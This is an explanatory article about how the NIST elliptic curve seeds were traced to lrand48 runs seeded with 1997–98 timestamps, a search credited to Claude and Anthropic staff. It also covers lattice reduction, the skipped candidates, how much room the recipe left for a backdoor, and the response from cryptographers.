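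Stricter rules allowed fewer curves. A procedure from Microsoft uses no seeds and looks for the smallest suitable coefficient, and variations on it gave hundreds of thousands of curves. Even the rule "take the fastest curve that meets these security requirements", the reasoning behind Curve25519, gave hundreds, because people can disagree about the requirements. Bernstein and Lange concluded that their criterion should perhaps be stricter and exclude curves like Brainpool's.

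Valsorda instead calls rigidity "overrated". He argues that no choice is objectively best, that reasonable people disagree, and that a clever designer can give rational arguments for many different curves. The experiments support all of this, but they also show how much a designer's freedom varies, so rigidity is a useful measure even if no design is perfectly rigid. A few hundred alternatives give a cheat less than ten bits of freedom, so he could exploit only a weakness that affected at least one curve in a few hundred. With an unexplained 160-bit seed, the only limit is how many seeds the cheat can test.

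Others doubt the principle itself. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom*, Dan Brown argued that a pseudorandom curve resists secret attacks better than a rigid one. The banking committee had asked for random curves for much the same reason. A curve with the smallest possible coefficient is special by design. Bernstein and Lange reply that nobody can say whether an unknown attack would work better against special curves or ordinary ones. In some related systems, the specially structured curves are the ones that resist the known attacks.

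Supporters of random curves wanted protection against a weakness that nobody yet knew and that affected only special curves, while supporters of rigidity wanted protection against a weakness the designer already knew. The NIST procedure was supposed to provide the first kind of protection. Because nobody had explained where the seeds came from, users had to trust the NSA for both.

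## How Claude found the random number generator

Anthropic employees had already looked for the joke behind the seeds and found nothing, according to Owen's *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (2026), which retells Anthropic's account of the search. The question Claude received in October 2026 did not mention the passphrase, according to Faridi, and Claude answered it in less than half an hour. The team claimed Valsorda's bounty at 01:07:51 UTC on 15 October, so the work must have happened in the first two weeks of the month.

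The question left out the passphrase, but Claude may well have come across the story in training, since it had been on the web for years. Unlike the bounty, though, the question did not assume that the seeds were hashed sentences.

### A guess about 1990s software

According to Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, Claude began by asking what kind of code from the late 1990s could have left a mathematical trace in the published numbers. Programmers writing in the language C at the time could use random number generators from the C library, the set of standard functions that comes with the language. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of these generators.

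This guess was much easier to test than the passphrase, because Claude didn't need to know the starting value. A simple generator computes each state from the one before, so neighbouring outputs are related. If a seed consists of several consecutive outputs, its parts must be related in the same way.

Claude wrote a scanner, a program that cut each seed into chunks and tested whether they looked like consecutive outputs of a C-library generator.

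### The zero bits

A seed has 160 bits, which make five words of 32 bits each. Claude noticed that in some of the seeds every one of the five words began with a zero bit. Anyone can check this by eye, since a number in base 16 has a zero as its top bit exactly when its first digit is between 0 and 7. These are the seeds of the B-curves, as NIST printed them in 2000:

| Curve | Published seed | Words that begin with a zero bit |
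|---|---|---|
| B-163 | 85E25BFE 5C86226C DB12016F 7553F9D0 E693A268 | 2 of 5 |
| B-233 | 74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3 | 5 of 5 |
| B-283 | 77E2B073 70EB0F83 2A6DD5B6 2DFC88CD 06BB84BE | 5 of 5 |
| B-409 | 4099B5A4 57F9D69F 79213D09 4C4BCD4D 4262210B | 5 of 5 |
| B-571 | 2AA058F7 3A0E33AB 486B0F61 0410C53A 7F132310 | 5 of 5 |

Four of the five B-curves have the pattern, but none of the P-curves do. Nine of the 25 words in the P-curve seeds begin with a zero bit, where chance would give 12 or 13. B-163, the B-curve without the pattern, is also the only NIST curve whose seed Claude could not trace, as Antipov notes.

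In a random string, each word has an even chance of beginning with a zero, so all five words of a seed will do so 1 time in 32. The NIST standard has ten seeds. According to Owen, Anthropic puts the chance at 1 in 5,810 that at least four of ten random seeds would fit this pattern.

Odds of 1 in 5,810 would not be strong evidence by themselves, because anyone who searches a list of numbers for any kind of oddity will probably find one. But SHA-1 produces zeros and ones about equally often in every position, so these zeros were evidence against the idea that the seeds were hashes. They also had a simple explanation that Claude could test much more strictly.

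The lead had been in print for 26 years in the B-curves, which hardly anyone uses. Even when announcing the solution, Valsorda wrote "no one uses those, so who cares" about them in a postscript.

### How lrand48 works

The explanation was lrand48, a function in the C library. It is a linear congruential generator, which means that it gets each new state by multiplying the old one by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the remainder after division by a third number. For lrand48 the rule is

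new state = (25,214,903,917 × old state + 11) mod 2⁴⁸.

The state is therefore a 48-bit number, with about 281 trillion possible values. After each update, lrand48 returns only the top 31 bits of the state, leaving the other 17 hidden. The lower bits of this kind of generator are not very random. In lrand48, the lowest bit alternates between 0 and 1 because the multiplier and the added constant are both odd.

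When a 31-bit number is stored in a 32-bit word, the top bit is always zero. A program that built each seed from five lrand48 outputs would produce exactly the pattern in the B-curves.

A miniature version with only 100 states shows how much such outputs reveal. At each step, the generator multiplies its state by 21, adds 7, and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 34, the next states are 21, 48, 15, 22, 69 and so on. If the generator outputs only the first digit of each, an observer sees 2, 4, 1, 2, 6. The first 2 means that the state was between 20 and 29. Of those ten states, only 21 leads to a state in the forties, so once the 4 appears, the observer knows the full state and can calculate every later one.

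The same reasoning applies to lrand48. With 17 bits hidden, each output leaves 131,072 possible states. Each state determines the next output, so at most 131,072 of the 2.1 billion possible outputs can come next. An unrelated number would be among them about once in 16,000 tries. After two outputs, usually only one state is left, and the third output has to agree with it in all 31 bits. This is much better evidence than the zeros, which could also have come from other C library functions that return 31-bit numbers.

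All linear congruential generators have regularities of this kind. The teaching page *Pseudorandom Number Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026) demonstrates a generator whose 16 possible outputs appear equally often, although each value is clearly related to the ones before it. Most practical generators have so many states that the pattern is too dense to see.

### lrand48 or drand48?

Anthropic says that the seeds came from lrand48, while Valsorda says drand48, but both functions use the same generator. They share a single 48-bit state, which a third function, srand48, initializes, and they update it with the same formula. The only difference is that lrand48 returns the top 31 bits of the state as a whole number, while drand48 returns the whole state as a fraction between 0 and 1.

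Anthropic's name for the generator fits the B-curves well, because the 31-bit words are what lrand48 returns. For the P-curves, Valsorda describes a program that drew one byte at a time with drand48. The usual way to get a byte from a fraction is to multiply it by 256 and drop everything after the decimal point, which leaves the top eight bits of the state. The top eight bits of an lrand48 output are the same byte, so the P-curve seeds cannot show which function the NSA's programmer called.

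### Why the P-curves were harder

Because the P-curve seeds were drawn one byte at a time, the unused top bit never entered them, and Claude had no telltale zeros to look for. Each call to the generator also revealed much less of its state. A B-curve seed holds 31 bits from each of five states, with 17 bits missing from each, while a P-curve seed holds 8 bits from each of 20 states, with 40 missing. One byte is therefore compatible with about 1.1 trillion states, compared with 131,072 for a 31-bit output.

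A seed's 20 bytes still contain enough information to recover the state, because just six bytes have 48 bits, as many as the state. In principle, a modern computer could try all of the roughly one trillion states that fit the first byte and see which one produces the rest. Claude used a much faster method, the LLL algorithm, which Owen calls a standard tool for generators that reveal only part of their state. It is named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, who published it in 1982.

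LLL works on lattices, which are regular grids of points that may be slanted and may have more than three dimensions. The miniature generator produces a two-dimensional lattice when each state is plotted on a horizontal axis and the next state on a vertical axis. For example, 21 followed by 48 becomes the point (21, 48). The hundred points all lie on one slanted grid, though they look scattered at first. The outputs 2 and 4 place the unknown point in the square between 20 and 29 across and between 40 and 49 up, so finding the hidden state means finding the grid point in that square.

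How hard it is to find the grid point in a particular small square depends on which steps are used to describe the grid. The generator's formula gives two steps that lead from any grid point to another: 1 across and 21 up, or 100 straight up. Combinations of these steps reach every point, but both steps are long and point in nearly the same direction, so it is hard to see which combination ends in the square. The steps "5 across and 5 up" and "9 across and 11 down" describe the same grid, but they are short and nearly at right angles, so one can use them to go almost straight to the right point. Replacing a bad set of steps with a good one is called lattice reduction.

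With two dimensions, a person can do this on paper. For lrand48, each byte that Claude used added a dimension, so the grid could have up to 20. The steps that come straight from the formula are up to 281 trillion units long. LLL shortens them. It doesn't always find the shortest steps, but at this size a computer can use it to find fairly short ones in a moment. With those, the computer can find the one grid point that matches the 20 known bytes. The point's coordinates are the full states, including the missing 40 bits of each.

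Claude could check each answer by running the generator from the recovered state. According to Antipov, the recovered states reproduce all 160 bits of the original seeds, which practically rules out a coincidence. The generator has only 2⁴⁸ possible starting states, while there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance that some state would produce a given random seed is about 1 in 2¹¹².

### Running the generator backwards

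Claude now knew the state the generator was in when it began to produce a published seed. To find out how the program had started, Claude had to go back through all the earlier candidates.

A linear congruential generator of this kind can be run backwards as easily as forwards. In the miniature version, multiplying by 81 undoes multiplying by 21, because 21 × 81 is 1,701, which ends in 01. To go back from 48, subtract 7 to get 41, then multiply by 81 to get 3,321, whose last two digits give the previous state, 21. Repeating the step takes 21 back to 34, the starting state. The multiplication in lrand48 can be undone in the same way, so every state has exactly one predecessor.

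When running the generator backwards, one can recognise the starting state by its last 16 bits, which srand48 always sets to 330E in base 16. The top 32 bits hold the starting value. Owen writes that Claude stepped each state back until it had this form. For P-256 that meant nearly 37,000 steps, to the state 33F507E2330E. Without the fixed ending, this is 33F507E2, or 871696354 in decimal, which is the Unix timestamp for an early morning in August 1997.

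The ending 330E alone would have been poor evidence, because the bottom 16 bits of the state repeat every 65,536 steps, and going back far enough from any state leads to one with that ending. The 32-bit number in front of it was better evidence. Read as clock times, the numbers for the seeds of all five P-curves, and for five more seeds from ANSI X9.62, fall between May 1997 and April 1998. A 32-bit clock reading can stand for any second in a span of 136 years, so a random number would fall in that period about once in 150 times. Several of the ten seeds led back to the same second, since the program sometimes continued after finding a curve and took the next one from the same run.

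The method did not bias the answers towards the period when the NSA was making its curves, because neither LLL nor the backward steps use dates.

### Claude's part and the humans' part

Retellings of the search attribute the technical steps to Claude. According to Owen, Claude guessed the type of generator, wrote the scanner, noticed the zeros, applied LLL and worked back to the starting values. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) also credits the model with identifying the generator from its high-order bits and recovering the internal state.

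The employee is known to have chosen the problem and posed it without assuming that the seeds came from a passphrase. This mattered because earlier searchers had mostly asked which sentence the NSA had hashed. It is less clear what the employee did once Claude was working, such as whether they gave it corrections or further hints. According to Antipov, Claude took half an hour to discover that the seeds came from a generator started with the system time. The work on other parts of the standard, such as the base points, may have taken longer.

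Valsorda instead credits ten people from Anthropic, who he writes "solved the riddle". He lists them by name, including Weis and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, and does not mention Claude. He was naming the people who had claimed his prize, so his post does not contradict the claim that Claude found the method. The list suggests that more people were involved than the one who typed the question, but he does not say what each of them did.

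## The recipe, its check and the parts still unexplained

The program that made the P-curve seeds was simple, apart from the work of counting points. As Valsorda describes it, it ran like this.

1. Read the clock as a Unix timestamp and pass it to srand48, which sets the generator's starting state.
2. Draw 20 bytes from the generator, one at a time. These are the candidate.
3. Put the candidate through the ANSI X9.62 procedure, which hashes it, derives b and counts the points on the curve.
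4. If the curve fails, go back to step 2 for the next 20 bytes. If it passes, keep the candidate as the seed.

For P-256, the clock read 871696354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The function srand48 turns that number into the state 33F507E2330E. The first update changes the state to B07CCA165101, whose top eight bits give B0, the first byte of the first candidate. Another nineteen updates complete the candidate.

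That candidate fails, and so do nearly all the later ones, about half of them because they give no solution for b. Candidate 1,842, bytes 36,821 to 36,840, is the seed NIST printed. It begins with C4 9D 36 08 and ends with 90.

The P-256 run began on a Friday at 9:52 p.m. local time in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. That would have been a sensible time to start a long job. The run's roughly 900 curves would have taken about 13 hours at 52 seconds per curve, the speed of the 1998 program that Bernstein and Lange cite. This is only a rough estimate, because the NSA's computer and program are unknown.

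### Ten seeds from six start times

| Curve | Start of the run (UTC) | Value passed to srand48 | Candidate number of the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 863966734 | 139 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 871002724 | 1,136 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 871696354 | 1,842 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 872952608 | 2,688 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 891607927 | 7,026 |

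The same recipe produces five more seeds from ANSI X9.62 with only one more start time. Three belong to the 239-bit curves prime239v1, prime239v2 and prime239v3, and came from the earliest run, which began at 15:49:03 UTC on 15 May 1997. The other two belong to prime192v2 and prime192v3, and came from the same run as P-192, after the program continued past its first success. It found prime192v3 at candidate 5,228 and prime192v2 at candidate 6,013, so the numbers in their names don't follow the order of discovery.

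The candidate number for P-256 is higher than 1,175, the limit Valsorda had suggested to people hunting for the passphrase. He had not allowed for the missing solutions for b, and the program also passed over an earlier candidate that would have worked.

### Reproducing the seeds

According to Owen, Anthropic's post gives the timestamps, the candidate numbers and short Python code that regenerates the seeds. Regenerating a seed doesn't involve elliptic curves. For P-256, a program only has to start the generator from the right timestamp, discard 36,820 bytes and print the next 20, which takes a fraction of a second.

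Valsorda wrote his own version in the programming language Go. Its output lists every candidate in each run that passes his tests, up to the last published seed. Producing such a list requires deriving the curves and counting their points.

He wrote his program to check Anthropic's claim, so he did not discover the method independently. This hardly weakens the evidence for the seeds' origin, because anyone can check again whether the output matches all 160 published bits.

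Unlike regenerating the seeds, his list also shows where the program would have stopped if it had taken the first curve to pass. It would have stopped at the published seed for P-192, P-384 and P-521, but earlier for P-256 and P-224. The recipe therefore explains where all ten prime-curve seeds came from, but not always why the NSA chose one candidate over another from the same run.

### The length of the order

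Valsorda found that the program must have applied two criteria that ANSI X9.62 does not mention. The first, which he calls "fairly clear", is that the program rejected a candidate if the order of its curve had more bits than the prime p.

For P-192, for example, the prime is just below 2¹⁹², and by Hasse's theorem a curve's order can be up to about 2⁹⁷ above or below the prime. About half of all curves over this field therefore have an order greater than 2¹⁹², which takes 193 bits to write. The extra rule excludes all of these curves as candidates for P-192, even those with prime order.

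The curve prime239v2 has an order larger than its prime, so the rule is not simply that the order must be smaller. The order is still below 2²³⁹, so both numbers have 239 bits.

Valsorda doesn't say why the NSA would have wanted this rule, but convenience is a plausible reason. ECDSA computes the coordinates of points modulo p and the two halves of the signature modulo the order. If both fit in the same number of bits, a programmer can store them in the same amount of space. On a 32-bit computer, a 192-bit number fills exactly six words, and a 193-bit number needs a seventh.

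The rule has no effect for P-256. The P-256 prime is about 2²²⁴ below 2²⁵⁶, and a curve's order can differ from the prime by only about 2¹²⁹, so no curve over this field can have a 257-bit order. The rule also has no effect for the 239-bit curves, so the candidates that the program skipped in those two runs must have failed for some other reason.

### The skipped candidates

Even with the length rule, the six runs contain 21 usable candidates, and only ten of them became published seeds. The table lists all 21 in the order the generator produced them, with the published ones in bold.

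| Run | Size of the curves | Usable candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997 | 239 bits | 36; 1,562; **2,185**; **2,320**; 2,491; 2,682; 2,863; **3,048** |
| 18 May 1997 | 192 bits | **139**; 2,198; **5,228**; 5,405; **6,013** |
| 8 August 1997 | 521 bits | **1,136** |
| 16 August 1997 | 256 bits | 876; **1,842** |
| 30 August 1997 | 384 bits | **2,688** |
| 3 April 1998 | 224 bits | 777; 1,485; 5,736; **7,026** |

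The program skipped one usable candidate for P-256, three for P-224 and seven in the two May runs that produced the ANSI curves. According to Owen, Anthropic doesn't know what criteria led to the skips, or whether they were an unintended artefact of the program. Skipping candidates is also a way to choose a curve, so these eleven skips affect how much freedom the NSA had.

The table shows no obvious pattern. The program skipped the first two 239-bit candidates, took the next two, skipped three and took one. Valsorda describes the missing rule as one that rejects about half of the valid seeds, but 21 cases are too few to estimate the proportion precisely. A rule that accepts only a third of usable curves would fit almost as well.

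Valsorda and the others who looked into this tried a number of explanations and found "no good fit". One of the two he mentions is that the program used the same generator while checking a candidate. Some methods for counting points or testing whether a number is prime need random numbers. If the program took them from the same sequence as the seeds, it would have used up bytes that could have formed the next candidate, and so could have skipped a good seed without testing it.

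Valsorda objects that the gaps are not regular. If each check had used one block of 20 bytes, for example, the program would have tested only every other block, and the published seeds would all have odd candidate numbers, but seven of the ten are even. The gaps could be irregular if only some candidates reached the stage that needed random numbers. Even then, the checks would always have had to use bytes in multiples of 20, because all ten published seeds start at a multiple of 20 bytes from the beginning of the run.

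The other explanation is that a bug made one of the algorithms return the wrong result about half the time. Such a bug is plausible in software that was close to the state of the art in 1997, but the explanation is hard to test because an unspecified bug could produce almost any pattern of skips.

A bug that made the program sometimes fail to recognise a good curve is more likely than one that made it give random wrong answers, unless someone checked the results afterwards and threw out the bad curves. If the program had often miscounted the points on a curve, some of the wrong totals would have happened to be prime, and it would have accepted bad curves about as often as good ones. But all ten published curves have a prime order.

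There may also have been a deliberate rule that nobody has guessed. A programmer might have preferred curves with some property that made calculations more convenient, as with the length of the order, and never written the rule down. To confirm such a rule, someone would have to find a property that the ten published curves share and the eleven skipped ones lack.

### The B-curves and the year 1984

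Claude traced the seeds of four of the B-curves (B-233, B-283, B-409 and B-571) to starting values that correspond to February 1984 when read as timestamps. The seeds cannot have been generated then, because neither elliptic curve cryptography nor SHA-1 existed yet.

Doubling the values, however, gives 17 April 1998. Owen reports Anthropic's suggestion that the program may have halved the clock reading before using it. At the start of 17 April 1998, Unix time was 892,771,200. Half of that is 446,385,600, which is the timestamp for noon on 23 February 1984.

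Doubling the values is a correction made after the fact to remove an impossible date. The best evidence for it is that it puts the four B-curve seeds exactly two weeks after the run for P-224. A badly set clock could also have produced a date in 1984, but then the closeness to the P-224 run would be a coincidence. Halving the clock value is the better explanation, though nobody has said why a programmer would do it.

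For the B-curves, the NSA also took whole 31-bit numbers from the generator instead of single bytes. Together with the halved clock, this suggests that the NSA used a different program for these curves, or at least rewrote the part that made the seeds. The two kinds of run were only two weeks apart, so the NSA may have been using both versions at the same time.

The fifth seed, for B-163, remains unexplained. It may have come from another generator, or from the same one in a way that Claude did not try. It is the only one of the ten NIST seeds whose origin is as unclear as it was in 2000. It is also the only one that could still be the hash of a joke, although nothing in it suggests this.

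### The base points

Like its seed, each curve's base point was an unexplained choice. Owen writes that Claude traced the base points of six curves to the random number generator in FreeLIP, a software library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers by Arjen Lenstra, one of the inventors of LLL. Anthropic's Python code also regenerates these six points. According to Anthropic, nobody had explained any NIST base point before.

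The six curves are the three 239-bit and three 192-bit ones from the runs of May 1997. P-192 is the only NIST curve among them. Antipov notes that the origins of the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 are still unknown. The divide between explained and unexplained base points falls between May and August 1997, so the NSA may have changed how it picked them that summer. Or it may have kept using FreeLIP in a way Claude has not worked out.

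The FreeLIP result also bears on why the program skipped seven usable seeds in May 1997. At the time, the NSA was using a second random number generator, FreeLIP's, for base points. If the routines for checking curves also took their random numbers from FreeLIP, they would not have used up bytes meant for seeds. This counts somewhat against the first of Valsorda's two explanations, but doesn't rule it out, because nobody has the program.

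For security, the origin of the base point matters much less than the origin of b. NIST's list of curves, *Recommended Elliptic Curves for Federal Government Use* (1999), requires the base point's order to be a large prime. The order is the number of copies of the point that must be added together to reach the point at infinity. Each P-curve has a prime number of points, so every point except the one at infinity meets this requirement. NIST could therefore offer its base points as samples and let users generate their own.

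No base point on such a curve is easier to attack than another, because anyone who can solve discrete logarithms for one can solve them for all. On the toy curve with 29 points, the base point is G = (0, 2) and the public key (18, 9) is 14G. Suppose the standard had used (11, 9), which is 3G, as the base point instead. An attacker who can solve discrete logarithms for G finds that the new base point is 3G and the key is 14G. The private key is then 14 divided by 3 modulo 29, which is 24, because 24 × 3 = 72 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 29. Changing the base point gives hardly any protection, because the attacker only has to solve one more discrete logarithm and do a division.

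By the same reasoning, a designer could not make a strong curve weak by choosing a special G. Changing b, however, usually gives a different curve with a different number of points, and solving discrete logarithms on one curve does not generally help with solving them on the other.

The backdoor in Dual EC depended on the choice of two fixed points, P and Q, and a secret number connecting them. ECDSA has only one fixed point, G. The other point in the calculation is the user's public key, and the number connecting it to G is the private key, which the user picks after the standard is published.

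## How much room the recipe leaves for a backdoor

To put a backdoor into P-256, the NSA would have had to know of a weak class of curves and try seeds in private until one gave a curve in that class. The recipe doesn't show what the agency knew, but it does limit how many seeds the agency could have tried. Until October 2026, the only known limit was the computing time needed to count points.

### Could the match be a coincidence?

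A seed is 160 bits long, but 39 bits are enough to specify where any of the ten prime-curve seeds appears in the generator's output. The start time takes 26 bits, because 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and another 13 bits can specify any of the first 8,192 candidates. The recipe can therefore produce at most about 2³⁹ different seeds from those two years, out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible ones. If a seed had come from anywhere else, the chance of finding it among them would have been 1 in 2¹²¹, a 37-digit number.

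Claude may have tried many generators and many ways of splitting up the seeds before something fitted, and each attempt made a coincidental match more likely. Even after a trillion attempts, though, the odds of such a match would be only 1 in 2⁸¹. The same recipe also fits ten seeds, which total 1,600 bits, while it takes only 286 bits to specify their six start times and ten candidate numbers.

The arithmetic also rules out that the NSA picked the seeds in some other way and fitted clock times to them afterwards, because almost no 160-bit string has a matching start time. Even a dishonest designer had to choose from the generator's output, so one can count his choices without knowing whether he was honest.

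### About a billion choices

Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and then any of the first 16 candidates that give a prime order. Two 365-day years have 63,072,000 seconds, and 16 candidates for each second make 1,009,152,000 choices, or "barely 30 bits of freedom".

The allowance of 16 is generous. The five P-curve seeds were all among the first four usable candidates in their runs, and the latest of all ten seeds was the eighth. The two years are also generous, at least for P-256. Menezes remembers receiving its seed in autumn 1997, so a start time in 1998 would have been an obvious fake.

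Someone more suspicious could allow the designer more than this. The table gives the count for P-256 under several assumptions.

| What the designer could choose | Usable curves to choose from | Bits of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first 16 usable candidates, from the true start time | 16 | 4 |
| The same, from any second in one week | 9.7 million | 23 |
| The same, from any second in 1997 or 1998 | 1 billion | 30 |
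| The same, from any 32-bit starting value | 69 billion | 36 |
| Any state of the generator at all | about 1 trillion | 40 |

The last row is an upper limit on the choice available to a designer who drew his seed from this generator one byte at a time, whatever he did with the clock. The generator has 2⁴⁸ states, and each produces exactly one 20-byte string. If one string in 256 gives a curve with a prime order, as Koblitz and Menezes estimate for curves of this size, about 2⁴⁰ of the strings are usable.

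He could also have varied the recipe, for example by using another generator from the C library or by halving the clock reading, as the NSA apparently did for the B-curves. A thousand equally ordinary recipes would add 10 bits. *How to manipulate curve standards* showed with its Brainpool-style curves that such small options add up. But all ten prime-curve seeds come from one recipe, and the earliest run dates from May 1997. A designer who changed the recipe in August to get a weak P-256 would have had to redo the earlier seeds to match.

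### Thirty bits and the 2017 technique

Bernstein and Lange's technique, which links a published curve to a weak one by isogenies, was the best reason to think a very small class of weak curves could be enough for a backdoor. Valsorda says the seeds' origin "completely" rules out the technique, because it needs 70 bits of freedom and the NSA had 30.

The 70 bits include curves that fail because their order is not prime, while the 30 bits cover only usable curves. In the scenario that Koblitz and Menezes describe, half of the 2⁷⁰ curves come from hashed seeds, and about one in 2⁸ of those has a prime order. That leaves 2⁶¹ usable curves, so the fair comparison is between 30 bits and 61.

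That is still an enormous gap. The technique works only if the published curve has the same order as one of the NSA's weak curves. There are about 2¹²² possible prime orders over the P-256 field, and in this scenario the NSA knows 2⁶¹ weak curves, so each usable curve has about a 1 in 2⁶¹ chance of matching one. A billion usable curves would raise the chance to about one in two billion, and the trillion in the last row of the table would raise it only to about one in two million.

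The NSA could have made up for the missing seeds with more weak curves, but it would have needed about 2⁹² of them and had to compute their orders to find the match. Koblitz and Menezes thought that even the 2⁸⁶ bit operations required in the original scenario were beyond the agency in 1997. Valsorda's "completely" is therefore fair for practical purposes.

### What a billion tries could still find

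Without isogenies, the designer would have had to find a seed whose own curve was weak. If one curve in a billion was weak, trying a billion usable curves would have given him a 63% chance of finding one. For P-256, a weak class that common would contain about 2²¹⁹ curves.

Trying them all would also have taken most of a year on half a million PCs of the time, so cost may have limited an agency with an ordinary budget for the job more than the recipe did.

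The finding therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor, but everyone else would have had to miss a class of weak curves this large for more than 25 years. Koblitz and Menezes originally argued that this is implausible, and their argument applies again now that the 2017 technique no longer undermines it.

Judged only by the number of choices, the clock explanation is not much more reassuring than the joke explanation. Bernstein and Lange counted well over a billion innocent-looking messages about a pay rise, which is about 30 bits, as with the clock. But the list of believable start times is limited, while anyone can think of another wording for a message. The NSA's behavior is a bigger difference. A designer who wanted an alibi would have prepared one and told people about it, but the agency never mentioned a clock, and Solinas told Bernstein something else.

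### Start times picked by trial

Owen points out that a clock reading can in principle be chosen. The srand48 function doesn't need the real time as its argument, so a programmer could have tried invented timestamps until one produced a weak curve. Valsorda's estimate already allows for this, since 26 of its 30 bits come from the freedom to invent the start time.

The low candidate numbers make such a search unlikely. The simplest way to look for a rare curve is to start the generator once and let it run. If one usable curve in a million were weak, that search would typically have gone through hundreds of millions of candidates, but P-256's seed is candidate 1,842. Spreading the work over a thousand machines wouldn't explain the difference, because each machine would still have gone through about a thousand usable curves, and P-256 was the second usable curve in its run.

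To end up with such low numbers, a cheat would have had to abandon each run after a handful of usable curves and start again from another clock reading. That makes sense only if he expected somebody to identify the generator and wanted the clock reading to look ordinary. But he could more easily have used a generator that nobody could trace, since the public had no explanation of the seeds anyway and the standard didn't require one.

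### Do the skipped candidates matter?

The program passed over 11 of the 21 usable candidates in its six runs, and nobody knows why. This is the least comfortable part of the finding, because people always suspected that the NSA had rejected secure curves until it got a weak one.

According to Owen, Anthropic replied that so few skips make it implausible that the agency selected weakened curves. The skip counts support this, since skipping candidates gave the designer no choice for P-192, P-384 or P-521, a choice between two curves for P-256 (one bit of freedom) and a choice among four for P-224 (two bits).

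If the skipped curves were strong and the published ones weak, roughly half of all usable curves would be weak, since the program accepted 10 of 21. Finding a weak curve would then not require a secret search, and about half of the curves that anyone else had generated at random would have the same flaw.

The designer could also have combined skipping with a search through start times. Valsorda allowed for 16 candidates to cover that case. This adds four bits to the 26 for the start time, no matter how the designer chose among the candidates.

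The post *The weird part isn’t the crypto — it’s the timestamp* (claudenews, 2026) calls P-224 and the base points the "real residue" of the mystery. P-224 has the most skips of the five P-curves, but three in a row is unremarkable. If an unknown rule rejects half of all usable candidates, a run starts with at least three rejections one time in eight, and the chance of this happening for at least one of five curves is about 49%.

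The NSA may still turn out to have applied the rule on purpose. Even then, because it accepts about half of all curves, it would give a cheat very little help in finding a curve from a class that contains only one curve in a billion.

### A poor generator and a good seed

A curve's seed doesn't have to be secret, so a curve made with lrand48 isn't necessarily unsafe, even though lrand48 is unfit for making private keys.

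The patterns in the generator's output don't carry over to the curve either, because the procedure hashes every seed before deriving b. The requirement for a curve seed is that nobody steered it towards a particular result. Here the weakness of lrand48 was even useful. Because the generator was predictable, outsiders could recover its state and find out how few alternatives there had been. If the NSA had taken its five seeds from a good hardware source of random numbers, no one could ever have explained them.

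Yet claudenews is right that knowing how the seeds were generated doesn't show that the parameters are secure: "Those are not the same claim." The post goes too far when it adds that the finding doesn't "magically produce provenance", because the finding is an account of where the seeds came from.

### Provenance and security

The recipe directly supports only the claim that nobody steered the seeds towards a small class of weak curves. People who discuss the finding tend to conflate this with two other claims, that the NIST curves are secure and that the NSA is trustworthy.

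An honestly drawn curve can still be weak. The chance is one in a trillion if the weakness affects one curve in a trillion, and one in three if it affects a third of all curves. If it affects every curve, the origin of the seed makes no difference.

This distinction became more than theoretical in December 2026. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and wrote that these lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Two days later *The New York Times* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the finding concerns elliptic curve cryptography. Anthropic discovered it in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November, according to the summary in TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞*. When asked about this, the companies only pointed to their joint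 statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) adds that the affected algorithm is unknown and the scope unverified.

Nothing public shows whether the weakness affects P-256. If it applies to elliptic curves in general, it applies to P-256 no matter who picked the seed or how. If it applies only to some curves, those who know it can check whether it affects the NIST curves. In October, Anthropic also told readers of its report on the seeds that there was "no action to be taken". The weakness doesn't contradict that advice, which concerned the seeds, because their origin gave nobody a reason to change keys or algorithms.

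The December report does affect Koblitz and Menezes's argument about the seeds, which relied on academic researchers having found no new weak class since 1997. If an AI model has now found a weakness in elliptic curves that all those researchers missed, their failure is weaker evidence than it seemed. The limit of 30 bits doesn't depend on how good mathematicians are at finding attacks, so it would hold even if the NSA had known things in 1997 that nobody else has discovered yet.

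### The NSA's good faith

Some accounts go further than the evidence. Cook writes that the Anthropic researchers "showed that the NIST curves were not seeded with a backdoor", and that Solinas found the seeds "in good faith". Antipov is more careful, calling a prepared backdoor much less plausible but noting that the finding doesn't prove mathematically that nobody sought a hidden property when choosing the curves.

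The people behind the program most likely acted in good faith. A clock, a standard library function and a seed from the first few usable candidates are what one would expect from a programmer who needed arbitrary strings and didn't think anyone would care about them. This also fits Koblitz and Menezes's view that the agency's defensive arm was not undermining standards in the 1990s, though it is only one episode, involving a few people in 1997 and 1998.

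The main reason to distrust the NSA has always been Dual EC, the random number generator it backdoored, rather than these curves. *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator* (Mui, Tang and Walsh, 2025), a class project at MIT, describes a variant that can have a backdoor even though, under suitable assumptions, it is a sound generator for everyone without the secret. Users of such a generator couldn't rule out a backdoor by examining its output, so they would still have to trust whoever chose its constants. The 1997 timestamps are not evidence of how the NSA chose the constants for Dual EC.

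## How cryptographers and industry responded

Valsorda paid the bounty in full, although its terms asked for the phrases behind the seeds and there were none. The Anthropic team sent him the real explanation about 40 hours before the company published it. He checked it with his own program before he announced the result, less than two hours after Anthropic did.

The team gave the money to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit, and the donation tripled the prize to $36,864. ISRG runs Let's Encrypt, which issues the free certificates many websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Amir Omidi, one of the ten people who claimed the bounty, had also put his own money into it. The cryptographer Matt Green was another backer.

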